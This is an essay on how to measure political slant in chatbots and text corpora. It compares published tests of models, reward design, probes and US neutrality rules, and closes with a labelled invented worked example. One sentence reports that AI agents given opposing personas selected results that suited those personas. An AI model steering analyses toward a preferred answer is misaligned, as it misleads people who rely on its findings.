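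The last row keeps only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquest, and this counted towards Gemini's balance. Judging from the percentages, the filter removed 11 of the 30 questions, and these 11 produced 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers.

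The filter is sensible if the aim is to detect a lean toward either party, since few people would call a model left-wing for opposing conquest. It also changes the baseline, because the Post required both sides of every question, whereas the replication requires them only where a sizeable share of each party's voters supports that party's side. A threshold other than 30% would select different questions.

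Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, then graded the remaining answers by a stricter rule that also counted answers that presented both sides but favored one. By that rule, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least slightly left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. The Post's figure of 80% therefore overstates how often GPT-5.5 ignores the right under ordinary conditions, but the direction of its finding is correct.

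### Model versions or baselines?

The companies' own results look far better than the Post's. OpenAI's estimate of under 0.01% dates from 2025 and the Post tested a later model, but the version is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on Anthropic's test (89% and 90%). The larger difference is that OpenAI's estimate covers every kind of conversation, while the Post's results cover 30 contested questions.

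Comparing results for a single model removes the effect of versions altogether. All of these are for GPT-5.5:

| Test | What counts as neutral | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's mirrored prompts | Both sides get equal help | 90% of pairs even-handed |
| The Post's questions, 30 words | An answer includes both sides | 17% both, 80% left only |
| The same questions, no limits or fringe questions | An answer includes both sides | 81% both, 16% left only |
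| The same answers, stricter grading | An answer prefers neither side | 73% lean left |
| Choosing between two policies | The middle of a scale of US politicians | −8.0, where Joe Biden is −9.4 and Mitt Romney +9.5 |

These results are compatible. GPT-5.5 produces about equally good arguments for whichever side a user requests. Its answers to open questions usually present both sides but somewhat favor the left, and this slant dominates when the answer has to be brief or choose a side. The model would therefore seem fair to someone who wants help with a speech but left-leaning to someone who wants its verdict.

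Some differences do come from model versions. OpenAI measured its 30% improvement by running one test on old and new models, so the baseline was the same. DeepSeek's results are harder to explain. Raters found its models neutral on average in 2025, while 70% of V4 Pro's answers were left-only in 2026. The questions were the same, but the model, answer length and scoring method all changed. Having a new group of raters score V4 Pro's longer answers would separate the effect of the model from the effects of answer length and scoring method.

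### A midpoint between two slanted texts

Phan and colleagues also needed a neutral reference point for training. For each of roughly 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two answers to "Tell me about [topic]", one with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin. A grader compares a model's answer with these two anchor texts and scores it from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as the balanced midpoint.

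The reward for an answer is its balance multiplied by its helpfulness:

reward = balance × helpfulness

An answer gets 4 points for balance if its score is 3, 2 points if its score is 2 or 4, and 1 point if its score is at either end of the scale. It gets 3 points for helpfulness if it is substantive, 1 if it sits on the fence and 0 if it is broken. The two values are multiplied, so the model can't do well just by hedging: a balanced but evasive answer earns 4, compared with 6 for a substantive one that leans slightly and 12 for one that is both substantive and balanced.

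The midpoint is neutral only if the two anchors are equally far from the centre. If the right-wing text is mild and the left-wing one is extreme, the midpoint is to the left. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model would inherit such an imbalance, and they audited anchors from four models. Gemini's two texts differed enough to be usable on 97.6% of topics, and GPT-5.5's on only 44.6%, partly because its left and right versions were often hard to tell apart. The audit shows that Gemini's texts leaned in the requested directions and differed clearly, but not that they were equally far from the centre. People from both parties could check that by rating the strength of each text without knowing its purpose.

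Training on the anchors, together with separate training for helpfulness, raised the balance score of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 20.9% to 61.5%. On the scale of politicians in the last table, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, which is closer to the centre but still about halfway to Biden. Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus view.

### A probe whose balanced answers aren't at zero

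Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for slant inside Llama 3.1 8B using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. Tam trained the probe on the model's internal states for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Positive scores indicate Republican text and negative scores indicate Democratic text. Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican tweets averaged 0.080.

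Tam then gave the model 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be". By Tam's reading, it completed all of them neutrally, usually by listing several perspectives. Yet the average score was 0.169, twice that of a Republican tweet. Anyone who treated the probe's zero as the political centre would conclude that these balanced answers were well to the right.

To find the source of the offset, Tam split the score into a constant and the contributions of thousands of features. The constant was 0.114, or 68% of the total. Tam attributes it to the average position of congressional tweets, which were also used to train the tool that split the score. That explanation seems incomplete, because any mixture of Democratic and Republican tweets should average between −0.086 and 0.080, which is below 0.114, unless the two sets of figures use different scales. Whatever its source,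 the constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't reflect the politics of any particular answer.

Most of the remaining offset that Tam could trace came from one feature, which responds to numbered lists, citations and formal prose. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam examined for this feature. Here, a chatbot's formal style makes it look Republican, so genre is again mistaken for slant. The formal prose of policy papers may have had the opposite effect in Rozado's phrase scores, making chatbots look Democratic. One remedy would be to score a large set of non-political sentences and take their average as zero.

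Tam uses the balanced completions to criticise forced-choice tests, in which a model must agree or disagree with a statement or pick one of two policies. The best known is the Political Compass, which Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* used to study whether chatbots had changed with the politics of Washington. A model asked whether the government should regulate corporations more can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides. Tam argues that the left lean found in many studies may be an artefact of this format.

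The format clearly matters, as the effect of the Post's word limit also suggests. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters saw a left lean in written answers that were free to present both sides. Tam's evidence comes from one small model released in 2024, and only Tam rated its completions. Forced choices can also reveal a slant that open answers hide. A reader of the LessWrong post points out that a model could always present both sides and still pick the left-wing policy every time someone asked it to choose. Users do ask chatbots to choose, so a forced-choice score is informative about those requests, though it is a poor guide to other kinds.

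### What the US rules leave undefined

President Trump's order of July 2025 requires AI models bought by the federal government to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Truth-seeking, one of its two principles, has a fairly clear baseline, at least for factual questions, because an agency can check a model's answers against the evidence, but the other, ideological neutrality, lacks one. The budget office's later guidance applies both principles to federal purchasing, but the principles don't specify whose opinions, which texts or what test should define neutral. Hall similarly complains in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's mandate does not yet explain how to define or measure ideological bias.

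A company selling GPT-5.5 could cite one real measurement, its 90% on mirrored prompts, as proof of neutrality, and an official who wanted to reject the model could cite another, the Post's 80%.

Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that the order's definition of bias points towards the government's position on contested issues such as diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. A zero point set there will move with each administration, much as the midpoint of congressional speech moves with elections.

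The two principles can also conflict. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and according to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, most Republicans used to cite that evidence proudly. A model that reports it today satisfies the first principle, but the Post's method would count its answer as left-leaning.

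## How to choose, test and report a baseline

GPT-5.5 can look even-handed or strongly left-leaning depending on the questions, baselines and scoring rules its evaluators chose. Evaluators can't avoid these choices, whether they are measuring a model or a training corpus, but they can check most of them and make them in an order that makes it harder to steer the result toward an answer they prefer.

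### Start with the question

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a framework from political science that separates a concept from the instruments that measure it. People mean many things by "political slant", so a researcher has to choose one explicit definition, then build an instrument that fits it, such as a classifier, a questionnaire or a set of scoring rules. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the vague concept to the instrument, which leaves readers unsure what the numbers measure.

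A definition of slant has to include the baseline. For example, a researcher could ask whether a corpus's news reports favour a carbon tax more than wire-service reports of the same events do, rather than just whether the corpus is biased. Researchers should settle the question first, because anyone who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can choose one that gives the answer they want.

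Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the example of COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending in the US justice system, to show that a dispute about measurement can be a disagreement about definitions. An investigation found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true, but when the groups' reoffending rates differ, a system like COMPAS can't meet both standards of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were debating values in mathematical terms. Whether zero slant should mean an equal split or a match with public opinion is also a question of values, so a better classifier won't settle it.

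The next choice is which population to measure. Wallach and colleagues distinguish the answers a system gives in typical use from those it gives when someone is trying to provoke it. OpenAI's and the Washington Post's figures for chatbot bias differ so much partly because they describe different populations. For a corpus, the measured share of slanted documents depends heavily on the denominator. In Dolma 3, left-leaning documents make up 64% of documents with a lean but under 4% of all documents. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) states its denominators explicitly. Its main figure covers only posts that a reader could meaningfully call misleading or legitimate, and a second covers all the posts that annotators labelled.

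### Match the baseline and test the instrument

The baseline should share the measured text's genre, date, topic and language as far as the question allows. Some researchers look for the largest differences in a body of text without using any information about the speakers, hoping that those differences are political. In *Measuring Polarization with Text Analysis*, Goet (2019) uses 6.2 million speeches from the British House of Commons to argue that in parliamentary speech they often aren't, and that a measure of polarisation needs to include the speakers' parties. The largest difference between a web corpus and its baseline is probably not political either, and matching the two removes some of the non-political differences.

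The same instrument should then measure both the target and the baseline. If a classifier makes errors at the same rates on both, a formula in *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, gives the effect:

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is how often the classifier correctly leaves out documents that shouldn't have the label. If both are 85%, the measured difference is 70% of the true one. The error makes slant look smaller but doesn't change its direction.

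Comparing a classifier's count with a human count gives no such protection. Suppose that 10% of the documents in both the corpus and the baseline are left-leaning. The same classifier would label 22% of the corpus as left-leaning (8.5% correctly and 13.5% by mistake). An accurate human count of the baseline would give 10%, so the corpus would wrongly appear to lean left by 12 points.

AI graders need the same treatment. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models from different developers grade pairs of passages, one for a position and one against it, on whether they gave each side equal help. The strictest grader rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and the most lenient 97.2%, but the graders agreed on which topics were least even-handed and which side got more help. A score of 90% from one grader therefore can't be compared with 95% from another.

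A measure of slant also shouldn't respond to other things, such as formality or mood. Measurement theorists call this discriminant validity. Researchers can test it with placebo topics, where the measure should find no slant, or by reversing the direction of the questions. In Barmettler's study, Grok voted against 45 of 48 Swiss proposals. It rejected 91% of those where a yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where a yes was the conservative one. A test with only progressive proposals would have made Grok look conservative, when it mostly seems to reject change in either direction.

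Finally, the evaluator should repeat the test. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. If rewording the prompts or drawing a new sample moves a slant score by five points, a three-point difference between two models means very little.

### Use baselines with different defects

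Nobody has a set of texts known to be neutral, so some of the best evidence comes from comparing several imperfect baselines, which are most useful when their defects differ. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other systems that treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and that this agreement would give a false sense of security. Two phrase indices from the same Congress have the same problem. Wire copy and a public survey make a better pair, because the survey doesn't depend on editors' judgement and the wire copy consists of documents, as the corpus does.

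Two measures may disagree because they measure different things, rather than because one is faulty. Engström, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Speech-based measurement of polarization using text-as-data*, a study of Swedish parliamentary speech. In Barmettler's study, a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted on the referendums. A model's stated principles may differ from its choices on concrete proposals, as they often do in people.

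An additional baseline can show how much each of two conditions contributes to the difference between them. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), wording a prompt in favour of a position moved models' stances 0.74 points from a survey baseline, while wording it against the position moved them only 0.23 points the other way. Comparing the two wordings directly gives a gap of 0.97 points but doesn't show that about three-quarters of it came from the favourable wording. The paper doesn't establish why the favourable wording had the larger effect.

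### Carry the errors into the result

*AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses a simple correction for classifier error:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Here q is the share of documents the classifier labeled, t is the share of true cases it catches, f is the share of other documents it labels by mistake, and p is the corrected share. The correction doesn't use precision, which changes with how common the label is. But t and f still depend on the kind of text. For example, the f of Ceron and colleagues' classifier on news articles was too high to also be its f on Dolma 3.

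The documents for estimating t and f should therefore come from the same population as the main sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing them with the same sampling design, because a test set chosen for convenience can make the correction wrong. Evaluators don't always do this. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies one set of error rates to a kind of comparison missing from its test set, and calls the assumption "plausible but untested".

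The confidence interval should include uncertainty about the error rates. *AuAu* does this with a joint bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly redraws both the main sample and the hand-labelled documents, recalculates p each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. If many documents come from the same website, the program should redraw whole websites, since near-identical pages aren't independent evidence. *Beyond survivorship bias* warns that the corrected interval can be too wide to be informative. If it is, the classifier is too weak for the question, and leaving out the correction would hide this.

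When a language model labels the same document five times, the five labels aren't independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested a method that assumes they are. The method's 95% intervals for one type of error missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings.

### Fix the choices and show every result

Even a careful evaluator has many defensible options. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend multiverse analysis, in which the evaluator lists the decisions, finds reasonable alternatives for each, discards combinations that make no sense and runs the rest. Specification-curve analysis, a closely related method, plots the results to show which choices matter and tests the results jointly.

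Linde and colleagues reran a study that had found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. They tried 144 combinations of keywords, cutoffs and statistical models, and every estimate the software could produce was positive. Another study had found that children who were similarly kind and helpful were more likely to spend time together. Only 47 of 324 combinations clearly supported that result, and 41 of those 47 measured similarity the way the original study had. The finding may still be true, but the support for it depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

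An evaluator should write down the options before seeing any results. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same data on immigration and welfare. They explored different analyses and then selected results that suited their personas, although the analyses had no major methodological errors. Linde and colleagues add that the list needs to be made public in advance, because choosing which alternatives count as reasonable can also steer the result.

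Researchers disagree about how to interpret estimates that vary with the choices made in an analysis. *IPMAN* (2026) contrasts looking at the range of estimates with looking at which choices produce which estimates. The second approach seems better for slant, because each baseline compares the corpus with something different. If a corpus is 14 points left of an equal split and 1 point right of the public, averaging the two figures doesn't give its slant. A report should therefore give a separate result for each baseline.

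A report should also document its baselines. Wallach and colleagues ask that every measurement come with its definition, its instruments and the checks on its validity. For a reference corpus, this means reporting at least its sources, dates, languages, sampling method and known defects. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" for AI systems, which would break slant down by dimension, list possible sources such as the training data, and differ by country and language. They leave open who should decide what goes on it. The idea is good, provided that each entry names its baseline, because a Swedish reader would learn very little from "Economic issues: left" without knowing what it was measured against.

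Ceron and colleagues want documentation for training data as well. They think letting people see what a corpus contains is more important than making it match some idea of neutrality.

### The dispute over neutrality

Fisher and colleagues agree that no neutral point exists, but they don't think this makes it pointless to measure distance from one. Besides their arguments about moderate views and inaction, they point out that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because its consequences are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to know. They propose eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse a question, avoid it, present every reasonable view or label its own bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, reflect each user's politics or disclose its leanings. The market can also offer many models with different slants.

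These approximations conflict. A model that reflects each user's politics can't also give everyone the same answer, so "approximately neutral" could describe two opposite designs. This may be the sceptics' best argument, because it applies even to people who accept an imperfect standard.

Supporters of equal treatment can reply that they don't need to find the centre. People who disagree about politics have to share tools, and they can accept a rule that would protect them if they were on the other side. Without such a rule, half the public has little reason to trust the tools. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge much of this case, including respect for people's autonomy and that reasonable people disagree. Equal treatment is also workable, although it is difficult to decide which requests count as counterparts. In Amayuelas and colleagues' study, all 11 models were least even-handed on gender,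 immigration and climate change, and a developer could act on that without a theory of neutrality.

Equal treatment can also produce false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". They also note that the quality of the available data may differ between political viewpoints, so balancing a corpus could mean adding misinformation. In a more extreme case, Ceron and colleagues point out that equal opportunity for every opinion would extend to defences of Nazism. An obvious objection to treating views unequally is that every side thinks the evidence favours it. An evaluator who can declare questions settled has a good deal of political power, and may use it without noticing.

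Separating factual questions from value questions resolves much of the disagreement between people who fear false balance and people who want fair treatment. For example, a model should report what the evidence supports about a carbon tax's effect on emissions, even if one party dislikes it. Equal treatment is the better standard for the question of whether the tax's costs are fair.

The sorting remains open to dispute. Fisher and colleagues drew up a decision tree for choosing how a model should respond, but they concede that a question such as whether humans cause climate change is hard to place in it, because people interpret its criteria differently. Sorting whole topics may also be too crude. Amayuelas and colleagues divided their 14 topics in advance into value-laden and technical ones, and expected the prompt's language to matter more for the value-laden topics. Language explained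 8.1% of the variation in the value-laden group and 7.1% in the technical group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, possibly because nearly every topic contains both facts and values. It would be better to have people of different politics who haven't seen the scores sort individual claims, and to report separately the claims they can't agree on.

### A full audit of the carbon-tax corpus

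All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the 1,000 documents in the carbon-tax corpus are news reports from 2019 to 2023, each from a different website. The researcher asks whether the corpus's news reports favour the tax, and chooses three baselines before seeing any results:

- an equal split, which takes no account of evidence or public opinion;
- 1,000 wire-service reports of the same events, which may share other journalists' assumptions;
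- a survey of 1,500 people from the same years, which counts people instead of reports.

The researcher also plans to count both reports and words, because a model learns more from a long report than from a short one.

The classifier labels 60% of the corpus's reports and 55% of the wire reports as favouring the tax. To test it on text without slant, the researcher runs it on 500 official notices of carbon-tax rates, and it wrongly labels five of them as taking a stance, an error rate of 1%. If the sample also included 2,000 reports that took no side, the same error rate would have added about 20 of them to the 1,000 reports behind the 60% figure. Even if the classifier had labelled all 20 as favouring the tax, removing them would lower that figure only to 59.2%.

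Mistakes about direction matter more. People read reports from each source until they have 200 that favour the tax and 200 that oppose it, and the classifier turns out to be right about 85% of each group in both sources. The corrected share for the corpus is

(0.60 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 64.3%

The same correction raises the wire-service share from 55% to 57.1%. The survey's 65% stays the same, because it didn't involve the classifier.

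Accounting only for sampling error, the original 60% has an interval of 56.9% to 63.0%. That excludes 65%, so a researcher who stopped there might report that the corpus is to the right of the public. The corrected interval, 57.5% to 71.1%, includes 65%, so it does not support that claim.

The table gives the slant in percentage points, with a plus sign where the corpus favours the tax more than the baseline does. The last column is based on word counts and on the assumption that long reports are no harder to classify than short ones. Reports labelled as favourable contain 56% of the corpus's words and 55% of the wire service's.

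| Baseline | Reports, uncorrected | Reports, corrected | 95% interval | Words, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | +10.0 | +14.3 | +7.5 to +21.1 | +8.6 |
| Wire service | +5.0 | +7.1 | −2.4 to +16.7 | +1.4 |
| Public survey | −5.0 | −0.7 | −7.9 to +6.5 | −6.4 |

The six corrected results range from −6.4 to +14.3, and their sign depends on the baseline. Counting words instead of reports moves the result for each of the three baselines about six points towards opposition to the tax.

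The interval for the wire service includes zero because the researcher estimated the classifier's errors separately for each source. If the researcher had assumed identical error rates and pooled the hand-labelled reports, the interval would run from +0.9 to +13.3, and the difference would count as significant. The observed rates match, but 200 reports of each kind are too few to show that the true rates are equal.

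The effect on emissions is a factual question, so the researcher treats it separately. People read all 400 reports that make a claim about it. A quarter deny that the tax reduces emissions, whereas 95 of 100 economists say it does, so an equal split would be a bad target here.

"The corpus leans left" would be a fair summary only of the comparison with an equal split. An honest report would say something closer to this:

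> Among the corpus's news reports from 2019 to 2023 that took a side on a carbon tax, an estimated 64% favoured it (95% interval: 58% to 71%). This is more than half, but not clearly different from wire-service coverage of the same events (57%) or from public support (65%). Of the reports that discussed the tax's effect on emissions, 25% denied an effect that 95% of the surveyed economists expect.
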